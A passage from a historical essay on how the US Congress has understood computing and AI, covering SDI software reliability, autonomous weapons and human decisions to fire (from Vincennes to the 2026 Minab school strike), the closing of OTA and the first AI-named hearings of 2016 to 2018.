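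The telephone comparison was the most concrete evidence for Buchsbaum's side, and McCarthy had used it too. Parnas objected that the network had been in heavy use for years and did not have to work against an enemy. People who designed and maintained switching systems at Buchsbaum's own company later supported Parnas in a letter to Congress. They wrote that new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when first added to the network, and that new software has about one error in every thousand lines even after rigorous testing. At that rate, a program of 10 million lines would start with 10,000 errors. Most might be harmless, but the engineers had to find the rest by using the system.

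Gordon's article doesn't report any senator's questions or conclusions, so it offers no evidence that a senator restated the argument. Three days after the hearing, the Congressional Record printed "Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems" over six pages, according to the index in GovInfo's *Technology*. At least one member of Congress thought the essays were worth circulating. They had already reached the White House. The Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron (Approved/Disapproved) September 1985 (3/6)* lists them in a National Security Council official's files for September.

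Buchsbaum and Parnas both accepted that the software would contain errors, so neither man's testimony supported the belief that testing would remove every bug. Buchsbaum argued that the system could survive its errors. Experts disagreed about this, so a senator who sided with him was not showing a misconception.

### The Office of Technology Assessment's finding

Later in December 1985, Congress passed a spending law that ordered OTA to study whether SDI was feasible and could survive an attack. In their report, the House and Senate negotiators also required the study to examine "the feasibility of meeting SDI computer software requirements". OTA delivered a classified version in August 1987. The public version appeared only in May 1988, after long negotiations with the Pentagon, and without three chapters on how an enemy might defeat the defence.

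OTA found "a significant probability" that the defence would "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time anyone used it in a real war. It defined such a failure as a loss of at least 90 per cent of the expected performance, so a system designed to destroy 10,000 warheads would fail catastrophically if it destroyed 1,000 or fewer. OTA called this threshold arbitrary and gave no figure for the probability, saying only that it was large enough to take seriously. The finding is therefore a judgement, and it does not mean that failure was more likely than success.

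To reach this judgement, OTA compared SDI with complex systems that people already trusted. It listed seven features of dependable systems:

| Feature | Telephone network | SDI |
|---|---|---|
| Long and heavy use | Yes | No |
| Predictable surroundings | Yes | No |
| Low cost of failure | Yes | No |
| Stable requirements | Yes | No |
| Well-understood predecessors | Yes | No |
| Simple design | Yes | Unknown |
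| Disciplined development | Yes | Unknown |

The unstable requirements were particularly difficult because Soviet decisions would partly determine how often programmers had to change the software. Changes to an old, complex program eventually introduce errors faster than programmers can remove them. The United States had built an earlier missile defence, Safeguard, in the 1970s, but it attacked warheads only near the end of their flight, and its tests involved one or two missiles at a time.

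SDIO disagreed with the finding. Its officials said the software problems were manageable and that the military had introduced other systems, including the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis ship defence, without testing them completely. *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, also called such criticism incorrect. But *Strategic Defense Initiative Organization software testing initiative*, a study of SDIO's own testing needs, identified gaps between what the defence would require and what testing technology was likely to offer.

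OTA's advisers included Parnas, so its finding was not an entirely independent confirmation of his argument. They also included Charles Seitz of the Eastport panel and Gerold Yonas, who had been SDIO's chief scientist. Some software developers took a middle position and thought it worth trying to build the system in stages, with realistic simulations and tests at each one, provided the government was prepared to abandon it if the tests went badly.

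No one built the system, so the central dispute remains unsettled. A much smaller defence did fail in the way Parnas had described. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia missed an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, and a tiny error in how its software calculated time had grown to a third of a second. Corrected software arrived the next day. The case shows how much military software depends on fixes made after it enters use, although one battery's failure is much smaller than the collapse of a whole defence.

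### How far Parnas changed Congress's view

Congress already doubted SDI before Parnas resigned, for reasons that did not depend on software. It cut $400 million from the programme's budget request in 1984, and Mohr expected a cut of at least $700 million in 1985. In June 1985 Sam Nunn, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, said that few informed people in either party came close to accepting Reagan's definition of SDI, according to a newspaper cutting in a file from the Reagan Library (2024). Nunn called the broad definition "a trap", because the public would discover that the goal was not achievable.

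Physicists had another advantage in the debate. *Speaking as scientists*, by the historian Rebecca Slayton, contrasts how the two professions described SDI. Physicists described a set of simple systems subject to fundamental laws, while computer specialists described complex systems and how people produce them. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that at least another decade of research was needed to learn whether laser and particle-beam weapons could work for missile defence. The panel could compare a laser's power with the power it needed, but Parnas had no such number for software, which left room for McCarthy's objection.

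Computer specialists had more influence in the 1980s than in the 1960s, when supporters of an earlier missile defence easily dismissed their warnings as pessimism. Slayton attributes the difference partly to their higher scientific status and their places on Pentagon panels, as Kanakia reports in *Who Speaks for Science?*. Parnas made the front page of the New York Times when he left one of these panels.

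The restatement test provides no good evidence that Parnas corrected anyone. The report test provides better evidence, because OTA adopted the main points of the argument in a study that Congress had ordered. However, a finding by Congress's expert agency is weaker evidence than a committee's own conclusion, because members can commission a study and ignore it. The request for a software analysis shows that the negotiators considered the question open. It came within weeks of the hearing, but also after months of press coverage, so the hearing may not have prompted it.

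Congress did not write the correction into law. It ordered a study and continued to fund the research, though with less money than the administration had requested, and it did not make funding conditional on solving the software problem. Parnas added a serious technical question to existing objections about cost and physics, but there is little sign that he changed how most members thought about computers.

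In 1989, a House science subcommittee took up unreliable software in *Bugs in the System*, a report on federal agencies. *Congress Finds Bugs in the Software* (Waldrop, 1989) summarised the report as saying that agencies were spending millions of dollars on late and faulty programs and millions more on repairing them. The subcommittee took a step away from the programmed-obedience view by treating faulty software as a normal result of government projects. But its emphasis on waste and delay suits programs that an agency can repair after they fail, and Parnas had warned about missile defence software, which could not be repaired after a failure.

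### Japan's Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

Congress also heard artificial intelligence described as a contest with Japan. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers, which would draw logical conclusions from large stores of knowledge. Its planners hoped the computers would also understand speech and translate languages. In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a widely read book that the United States could lose its lead in computing.

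In 1983 two House science subcommittees held hearings that treated Japanese technological advances as a danger and joint research ventures between American companies as a possible response. American computer firms had recently formed a research consortium, but feared lawsuits under competition law. Within about a year, the argument about Japan had contributed to the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which reduced this risk by limiting the damages that registered research ventures might have to pay. The argument about unreliable software led to a study instead.

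The Pentagon responded with the Strategic Computing programme, which its advanced research agency, DARPA, announced in October 1983 with a plan to spend $600 million over five years. DARPA wanted to demonstrate the technology in a robot vehicle, a computer assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. It justified the programme mainly on military grounds, but fear of Japan helped to win support. Senators asked DARPA's director in 1984 whether a computer might one day decide to fire, but when members of Congress discussed the risk of AI, they mostly meant the risk of falling behind a rival.

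Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that also opposed SDI, raised a different risk in 1984. It argued that AI weapons would behave unpredictably in situations their designers had not foreseen. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jacky recalls that the programme funded the research of some of the computer scientists who defended it. Jacky was an opponent and describes their arguments harshly, but they did have a financial interest, as did the companies asking for help against Japan.

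The Japanese project ended in 1992, after spending roughly $400 million. Its researchers built working parallel computers, which used many processors at once to draw logical conclusions. But ordinary computers had improved so quickly that few customers wanted specialised ones, and the ministry offered the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners. The project also relied heavily on expressing knowledge as logical rules, an approach with some of the weaknesses Parnas had criticised in American AI. Later advances in AI came mainly from systems that learn from data.

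The fear of Japan was reasonable in 1983. Japanese firms were taking over the market for memory chips, and the House subcommittees had no evidence that could have shown that Japan's project would disappoint. The project did not give Japan the lead in AI, but the general point that a rival's progress can matter still held. Members of Congress would make it again about China, a much stronger competitor in AI than Japan had been.

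## 1970 to 2026: autonomous weapons and the human decision to fire

The officers who rejected NORAD's false alerts in June 1980 could compare two sources of data and had a few minutes to do it. Members of Congress have often wanted similar protection against automated weapons, and have usually asked for it by insisting that a human being decide to fire. They could mean any of three safeguards:

- A person can veto the attack, for example by pressing a cancel button.
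- A person has enough time and information to judge whether the target is the right one.
- A person answers for the result afterwards, to a superior, a court or the public.

A weapon can have one of these safeguards without the others. A radar operator with a cancel button who sees only the computer's conclusion can veto the attack but cannot judge it. A general who approved the weapon's rules six months earlier may have to answer for the result without ever having seen the target. Members who hold the human-check view tend to assume that a weapon with one of these safeguards also has the other two.

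### The electronic battlefield

During the Vietnam War, American aircraft dropped sensors along supply routes in Laos to find trucks at night. *Igloo White* (1971), a report on the programme, describes early models, including a microphone that hung in the treetops or stuck in the ground and a sensor that detected only vibrations in the soil. Aircraft relayed the signals to computers in Thailand, where analysts estimated a convoy's position. Pilots could bomb that position without seeing what was there.

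In 1970 Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin complained that the sensors "cannot discriminate between soldiers and women and children" and broke easily under rough treatment. Barry Goldwater, who later investigated the false missile alerts, objected that Proxmire had given away a secret so sensitive that the Armed Services Committee had been unable to hold hearings on it, but he did not answer Proxmire's criticisms.

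A subcommittee took up the subject on three days that November, and the Senate Armed Services Committee published the transcript as *Investigation into electronic battlefield program* (1971). Goldwater thought the system might be one of the greatest advances in warfare since gunpowder.

The evidence about the sensors supported Proxmire. GAO reviewed the group that developed them and found that the military used them mainly in areas where it took any movement as a sign of unfriendly activity. The sensors did not distinguish soldiers from civilians, so officers assumed in advance that there were no civilians. A villager walking home might shake the ground much as a soldier did, although supporters could reasonably say that a line of trucks on a jungle road at night was almost certainly military. The analysts in Thailand could decline to send aircraft, but a vibration gave them little reason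 to do so.

### The senators' question of 1984 and the law of 1987

On 25 April 1984, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on President Reagan's missile defence programme. Senators Paul Tsongas of Massachusetts and Joseph Biden of Delaware asked Robert Cooper, the director of DARPA, whether a computer would decide to fire. The hearing transcript is titled *Strategic defense and anti-satellite weapons* (1984).

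Roland (2002) recounts the exchange in *Strategic Computing*, a history of DARPA's programme of that name. The senators asked how much time there would be to decide whether to fire at missiles whose motors were still burning, and whether anyone could realistically notify the president and get an informed decision. Cooper called the question hypothetical and Tsongas's argument spurious, and accused Biden of turning the hearing into a "carnival". Biden answered that Cooper had convinced him he did not want the programme "in the hands of a man like you".

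In a sharper version reported by newspapers at the time, Tsongas suggested running R2-D2, the robot from *Star Wars*, for president because it would always be online. He then asked whether anybody had told Reagan that he was out of the decision. George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, said he certainly had not.

Here the senators had understood the problem, but Cooper did not address it. According to Roland, neither Cooper nor his superior, Richard DeLauer, believed that the missile defence could work, but Cooper kept his doubts to himself because he was trying to be loyal to the administration. A committee that questions an official about a programme hears the administration's position, and may have no way of learning that the official disagrees with it.

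Congress required a human decision by law three years later. Section 224 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (1987) forbids any federal agency to plan, fund or support command systems for missile defence that could start directing lethal fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority".

The word "affirmative" in section 224 means that a veto is not enough. If an operator had only a veto, the weapon would fire when nobody acted, but under section 224 it does not. This protects against false warnings like those of June 1980.

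The section does not specify how much time the person must have or what the person must know. Suppose a missile's motors burn for 180 seconds, satellites need 45 seconds to confirm the launch, and an interceptor needs 90 seconds to arrive. That leaves 45 seconds for a decision. An officer who presses a button in that time has made an affirmative decision, but almost certainly by relying on the computer's analysis. An agency might even argue that an official who switched on the whole system during a crisis had made the required decision for every shot that followed, and the text does not clearly exclude that reading.

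The section is also narrow. It covers only defences against ballistic missiles whose motors are still burning or that are still releasing their warheads. It does not apply to ships, aircraft, drones or defences that shoot at warheads later in flight. The section was still law in early 2025, when President Trump ordered work on space-based interceptors that would attack missiles in this early phase.

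Section 224 made law of one narrow point, that a computer should not start the firing. Its link to the 1984 hearing is only circumstantial, because many members of Congress objected to the missile defence programme in the years between, for a variety of reasons.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combination of radar, computers and missiles that can track many aircraft at once. Aegis can fire automatically, but that day Captain Will Rogers decided to fire, with officers there to advise him.

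The Navy's investigation, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's computer tapes with what the crew remembered.

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | About 12,000 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |
| Transponder | A civilian code | A military code as well, which they associated with F-14 fighters |

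The aircraft had taken off seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that both airliners and fighters used. Rogers had less than four minutes to decide whether to fire, while his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. Intelligence had warned of a possible attack around the Fourth of July holiday. The investigators thought the military code probably came from another aircraft on the ground, because an operator had left a device aimed at the airport after the airliner flew on. After someone said "F-14", the crew appear to have interpreted later information to fit that identification, which the investigators called "scenario fulfillment".

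The equipment made the mistake easier. The large screens in front of the captain showed an aircraft's position and heading but not its altitude. To find out whether it was climbing, someone had to read a number on a small display, read it again some seconds later and compare the two. Later analysts noticed that the system had also changed the airliner's track number and reused the first one for an American aircraft that was descending a long way off, so anyone who asked about the old number would have heard about the wrong aircraft.

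The Senate Armed Services Committee questioned the Navy's investigators in September 1988. In October, psychologists including Richard Nisbett and Paul Slovic testified to the House Armed Services Committee. They explained that people who expect an attack see ambiguous signals as an attack, and that stress narrows attention, so a frightened crew looks for less evidence and considers fewer explanations. This directly challenges the human-check view, because the person can be the part that fails. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft and had concluded it was not a threat.

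The Vincennes is still a disputed example. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected that identification. P. W. Singer, a writer on military robots, has given nearly the opposite account, in which the crew trusted a computer symbol that made the airliner look like a fighter. The Navy's findings fit neither version exactly. Aegis measured altitude and speed correctly and received the civilian code, but people made the identification, and the symbol on the screen showed their decision.

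The Navy changed its practice in line with this evidence. In 1990 it began a research programme on tactical decisions under stress, which developed experimental displays that listed side by side the evidence for and against a hostile identification. The investigators had recommended better displays before the psychologists testified, so the hearings were at most one of several causes.

Everyone knew that Rogers had given the order to fire, but the Navy did not discipline him. The United States paid the victims' families $61.8 million in 1996, eight years after the shootdown, without admitting legal liability.

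### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. Kahn and colleagues divide it into errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which they act on the machine's wrong advice. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

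In March 2003, during the Iraq war, the Patriot missile system's software classified a returning British Tornado as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. This was a clear error of commission. In April another Patriot battery shot down an American Navy fighter and killed its pilot. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. People were in control of both batteries, and the crew that shot down the Tornado made the kind of affirmative decision that section 224 requires for missile defences in space.

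Greater accuracy does not necessarily solve this, because people may stop checking a system that has been right many times in a row. A research review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more such errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

Training may help. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point an exercise that members of the public in nine countries had done in an earlier survey. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, some of it wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system or a human analyst, and they could change their answer.

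The comparison group was 702 young people with some university education. In the easier rounds with AI advice, they followed wrong advice in 9 per cent of trials, and the cadets did so less often. The cadets also took the adviser's testing into account, changing their answer in 8.5 per cent of trials when it had been tested extensively and in 4.6 per cent when testing was still under way. The comparison group changed theirs almost equally often in both cases.

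Military education probably doesn't explain the whole difference. In the practice rounds the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, against 52 per cent for the public, so they had better reason to trust their first answer. The public had also taken part three years earlier, and included people from countries as different as Sweden and China. The cadets were answering a survey for a little course credit, and they were in no danger. The study is encouraging evidence that automation bias varies with people and their preparation, but it can't show how officers behave in a war after several nights without sleep.

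### A target for unmanned vehicles, and the drone hearings

In the defence authorization act of October 2000, Congress set the armed forces a goal of making one-third of deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010 and one-third of ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. John Warner, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, wanted to spare American lives. The goal concerned remotely controlled machines, which still have a human operator, so it did not conflict with the principle behind section 224.

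The forces missed both dates. Partly to help meet the goal, DARPA offered a prize in 2004 for a driverless vehicle that could cross 142 miles of desert. The best entrant traveled about seven miles. Members had been far too optimistic about the timetable, the opposite of the far-future view.

Remote control can also give engineers a reason to do without the operator, because an enemy may jam the radio link and a vehicle that stops whenever it loses contact is not much use in battle. Engineers can solve the problem by letting the vehicle choose its own targets until contact returns. Congress had asked for the unmanned vehicles without saying what they should do if they lost contact.

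By 2010, pilots in the United States were regularly firing missiles from drones over Afghanistan. That year, a House oversight subcommittee under John Tierney of Massachusetts held two hearings called "Rise of the Drones". The March hearing covered the technology and its future, and the April hearing examined whether the strikes were lawful. In April, David Glazier, a law professor, warned that CIA officers who operated drones could be prosecuted in the countries where the strikes took place.

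A strike in Afghanistan a month before the first hearing bore more directly on whether operators can judge a target. On 21 February 2010, a Predator drone's crew watched three vehicles for more than three hours, and American helicopters then attacked the convoy, killing up to 23 civilians. The Army's investigation found that the crew had reported inaccurately and played down signs of children in the group. Operators need time to make a good decision, but this crew had far more of it than Rogers, as well as live video, and still seems to have made a similar mistake by interpreting what it saw as the attack it was looking for.

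### Directive 3000.09 and General Selva

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 and kept this phrase.

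The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot, though many people believe it does. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use, and developers must show through realistic testing that the weapons work as intended. The directive exempts some weapons from this review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attack. The Congressional Research Service has had to explain to members of Congress that American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons.

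The meaning of "appropriate" depends on the weapon. A commander might exercise judgement by releasing a weapon where only enemy warships can be and letting it choose among them. Defenders of the wording say that a rule requiring a person to approve every shot would disable the defences that protect sailors from missiles arriving in seconds. Critics reply that the phrase is vague enough to allow almost anything. Both sides are probably right. The directive is also only department policy, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

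At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in July 2017, Gary Peters of Michigan asked General Paul Selva, the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, about the directive and pointed out that adversaries might not share America's scruples. Selva said it was not reasonable to "put robots in charge of whether or not we take a human life". He wanted to keep the ethical rules of war because he feared releasing robots that people could not control, but he also thought the military should study such weapons to defend against them.

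News reports of the exchange said the directive required a human operator in the decision. Selva had stated a principle, not what the directive required, and a listener could easily confuse the two. His answer also did not address the harder case, in which a person decides using information that a machine has selected.

### Maven and the Minab school strike

That case became urgent in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, which combines images and other data to help officers find targets. Maven is not an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, because a person approves what it recommends. According to Kahn and colleagues, an Army unit of twenty people had used it before the war to match a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the war with Iran, it reportedly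 gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is about one every 86 seconds, but many officers work at once, so each target could have received more attention than that. Reviewing each of 1,000 targets for half an hour would take 500 hours of work, or about 21 people working for the full 24 hours. The pace is compatible with careful review or with almost none. If a system were right about 99 targets in 100, a list of 1,000 would still contain about ten mistakes, which reviewers would have to find among 990 sound recommendations.

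On the first day of the war, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Death counts differ. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and by most accounts about 120 or more were children.

The cause is known only from press reports. Bloomberg, citing officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review, attributed the strike to flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, relayed this account, but its headline gives AI as the only cause. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

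Others dispute the part about the software. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) reports that Palantir, which supplies Maven, says there is no evidence its product was at fault. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. In *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (The Next Web, June 2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, says that a human makes the final decision and that he doesn't know what part, if any, Claude played in the strike.

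Blame for the attack is also disputed. President Trump at first accused Iran. The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The American government has said that it never intentionally targets civilians, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Senators demand Pentagon release Iran school strike investigation findings*.

In October David Petraeus, a retired general who once commanded American forces in the region, said he believed that a human had made the final decision at Minab. This was an informed opinion, not a finding. It is compatible with Bloomberg's account, because over-reliance on AI requires a human decision-maker. If the satellite image was out of date, an officer who checked Maven's recommendation against the same image would have seen the same wrong target. Catching the error would have required a newer image or a reason to ask how old this one was.

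The Pentagon opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed people who took part in the strike. The military put off a separate review of the intelligence, according to a CNN report cited in the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. On 13 July, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand of New York demanded the investigation's findings within a week, according to ARY News' *Probe of Iran school strike release demanded* (2026). The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

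News coverage of the strike up to late November mentions the senators' demands but no public hearing on it. Members may have raised it at hearings on other subjects or in closed briefings. A committee that took up the strike would need to ask how old the image was, how many minutes the officer spent on it, what warnings, if any, reached the officer, and how often that officer had rejected Maven's recommendations before. It would learn little by asking whether a human approved the target, since nearly everyone already says one did.

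## 1995 to 2022: the loss of Congress's technology office and the first hearings named for AI

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed in 1995. Congress had created it in October 1972 to give members early notice of what new technologies might do, and in 1988 it had warned that missile defence software might fail in its first battle. Its governing board had six senators and six representatives, equally divided between the parties, according to the OTA's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996).

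A committee chair usually asked for a study, and the board decided whether to approve it. Staff then assembled a panel of outside experts and interested parties, who commented on drafts but did not control the conclusions. The finished report normally set out several options for Congress without choosing one. By 1995 OTA had produced nearly 750 assessments, background papers and other works, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*. The office had about 200 staff and a budget of $22 million.

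Republicans won both chambers in 1994 after promising to cut Congress's staff, and OTA was a small agency with few defenders among voters. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, an essay from the months before the closure, quotes the Senate Republican Policy Committee's argument that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of OTA's duties. Congress stopped funding OTA but never repealed the law that created it, so the agency still legally exists.

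### What took OTA's place

Nothing replaced OTA for seven years. In 2002 Congress asked GAO, its auditing agency, to try technology assessments, and GAO's first was about biometrics at the border, including facial recognition. Sargent (2020), in *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history for the Congressional Research Service, counts 16 such assessments by 2019, fewer than one a year. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment* credits GAO with 157 reports over a similar period, but that number includes all its work on science and technology. The center also notes that GAO and the Congressional Research Service both have fewer staff than when OTA existed.

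In 2019 GAO opened a science and technology office and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140. That year the House Appropriations Committee approved $6 million to reopen OTA, but the final spending law omitted the money. A study Congress commissioned from the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening the two existing agencies. It did not evaluate reviving OTA, because Congress had already been building up GAO for years.

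At a hearing in June 2018, Bill Foster of Illinois, a physicist and one of OTA's main advocates in the House, complained that GAO's new report on AI relied on a meeting of experts held a year earlier. He also asked whether anyone on the panel thought Congress had enough technical capacity, and Randy Weber of Texas, the Republican in the chair, said "I can answer that" before the witnesses could reply. Foster remembered OTA as a source of "immediate high-bandwidth advice". Its formal reports took longer, and the public version of its missile defence study appeared 29 months after Congress ordered it. Members probably benefited more from having a permanent staff they could telephone.

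### Senator Cruz's "first" hearing

On 30 November 2016, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas chaired a Commerce subcommittee hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". In his opening statement, Cruz called it "the first congressional hearing on artificial intelligence". The press release that includes the statement, *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Senator Ted Cruz), says more narrowly that no earlier hearing had dealt solely with AI. The Register (2016) called the hearing the Senate's first on AI.

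The narrower claim may well be true, but Congress had already examined most of the subject. Cruz said Congress would need to consider what AI meant for work, privacy and competition with foreign governments. Committees had held hearings on machines and work since 1955, on computers and privacy since 1966, and on competition from Japan in computing in 1983. In 1984 senators had asked the director of DARPA whether a computer might decide to fire. OTA had included a case study of AI in a 1985 report on information technology. Six months before Cruz's hearing, the Joint Economic Committee had held one on robots and automation.

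Cruz mentioned the assembly line, the internet and a chess computer in his statement, but none of this congressional history. This is only modest evidence that the history had been forgotten, since opening statements are not meant to be histories and staff often draft them. Senator Bill Nelson of Florida, who had questioned a teenage hacker at the 1983 House hearings, asked at this one, "If a whole occupation is suddenly displaced, what do we do?" Inverse reports that Nelson cited Elon Musk's prediction that people might depend on the government for a living. The National Commission of 1966 had spent a year on that question and recommended a guaranteed minimum income for families.

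The five witnesses were Greg Brockman of OpenAI (then a small nonprofit laboratory), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon University, a NASA scientist and a cancer researcher. In his written testimony, *Statement of Greg Brockman*, Brockman also called the hearing a "first opportunity" for senators to understand AI's effects. The Register's account focuses on how the United States could stay ahead of its competitors. The Computing Research Association wrote in *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016) that senators seemed particularly interested in removing barriers to innovation.

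### The Game Changers hearings

Will Hurd, a Texas Republican with a computer science degree, and Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, led a subcommittee of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform that held three hearings titled "Game Changers" in 2018. The witnesses at the first, on 14 February, were Amir Khosrowshahi of Intel, Charles Isbell of Georgia Tech, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI and Ian Buck of the chip maker NVIDIA. The committee published the transcript as *Game Changers* (2018).

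Hurd began by saying that Hollywood's picture of AI was wrong, and the witnesses agreed. Members asked about practical harms instead. Kelly described software that some judges used to predict whether a defendant would offend again. It had wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as white ones. Buck replied that there was "nothing biased about AI in itself as a technique" and that bias came from the data. Isbell added that people also introduce bias when they decide which problem to solve and what questions to ask. As a student in the 1990s, Isbell had broken colleagues' face recognition programs because the colleagues had developed them on pictures of people with lighter skin.

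Etzioni called AI a tool that works beside a person, and said the arrangement would serve well "so long as we don't just rubber stamp its decisions". That is the most important condition of the human-check view, and the Patriot crews of 2003 had shown that it is hard to meet. Etzioni also opposed a legal requirement for transparency, and asked whether a patient would prefer a diagnostic system that was 80 per cent accurate and easy to explain or one that was 99 per cent accurate and opaque. The question is fair, but it depends on someone having measured the 99 per cent accuracy on patients similar to the one being diagnosed.

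When Kelly asked how much the government should spend on research, Etzioni said "much more than China", but did not know how much China was spending. Khosrowshahi, whose company sold chips for AI, asked for "a light touch" in regulation. Etzioni praised the phrase but wanted rules for particular uses, such as self-driving cars and talking toys.

At the second hearing, in March, federal agencies testified about their own use of AI. The witnesses at the third, in April, were Gary Shapiro of the Consumer Technology Association, Ben Buchanan of Harvard, Jack Clark of OpenAI and Terah Lyons of the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed group. In September the subcommittee's leaders published a white paper, *Rise of the Machines* (Hurd and Kelly, 2018). It chiefly recommended more federal research spending to keep the American lead over China. It also called for agencies to make sure that algorithms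 used for important decisions about people were open to inspection.

The white paper cited two estimates of how many jobs were at risk. A 2013 Oxford study put 47 per cent of American employment at risk, while a 2018 study of richer countries found about 14 per cent of jobs at high risk. Much of the gap arises because the first study rated whole occupations and the second looked at the tasks within each job. Hurd and Kelly concluded that the future of work was uncertain and recommended retraining, as Congress had in 1962.

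Their treatment of killer robots was closer to the outside-threat view, because they feared that Russia and China would build autonomous weapons without ethical limits. A year earlier, General Selva had warned senators about American robots that people could not control. They grouped AI's challenges under workforce, privacy, bias and malicious use, none of which obviously covers a system that does harm without being misused.

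### "Decades away"

The white paper limited its examples to narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task, such as recognising faces. General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, would handle most intellectual tasks about as well as people. The subcommittee had reason to set general AI aside. In February, Thomas Massie of Kentucky, who had worked at MIT's AI laboratory in the 1990s, had asked all four witnesses when a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires it to be mistaken for a person in conversation.

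Two House Science subcommittees took up the same subject on 26 June 2018. According to the charter from the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, the hearing was partly about the difference between narrow and general AI. Barbara Comstock of Virginia, who chaired it, said in her opening statement that "we are decades away from realizing such AGI systems". The witnesses were Brockman, GAO's chief scientist Tim Persons, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who spoke mainly about education and diversity. The committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018) records a disagreement between two of the witnesses.

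| Witness | Date | Answer about human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Khosrowshahi, Intel | February 2018 | "Twenty-plus" years to the Turing test |
| Isbell, Georgia Tech | February 2018 | Jokingly, the day after his own death |
| Etzioni, Allen Institute | February 2018 | The Turing test much sooner, but true human-level AI in 20 to 25 years or more |
| Buck, NVIDIA | February 2018 | Decades, so like worrying about overpopulation on Mars |
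| Persons, GAO | June 2018 | Unlikely for decades, "if at all" |
| Brockman, OpenAI | June 2018 | Uncertain, but nobody could confidently rule it out soon |

Brockman based his argument on OpenAI's finding that the computation used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, increasing 300,000-fold. At that pace, such an increase takes a little over five years. Under Moore's law, the usual rule of thumb for progress in computer chips, computation would have grown about twelvefold over the same period. Brockman did not predict when general AI would arrive, and said that forecasters were "in a fog" while computation grew this fast.

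Daniel Lipinski of Illinois noticed the conflict and asked both men to explain it. Persons said that many experts were "mildly skeptical" because human intelligence was hard to define, let alone imitate. Lipinski then cut the answer short and asked about jobs. He had understood the dispute and his five minutes were running out, so his change of subject was not an example of the jobs-first view. Still, the most important disagreement of the hearing got only a few minutes.

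Foster came closest to passing the restatement test. He had used neural networks in physics in the 1990s, and he told Brockman that the algorithms had changed little since then but the difference in computing power was "breathtaking". He said there would be "a huge leap forward" even without new ideas.

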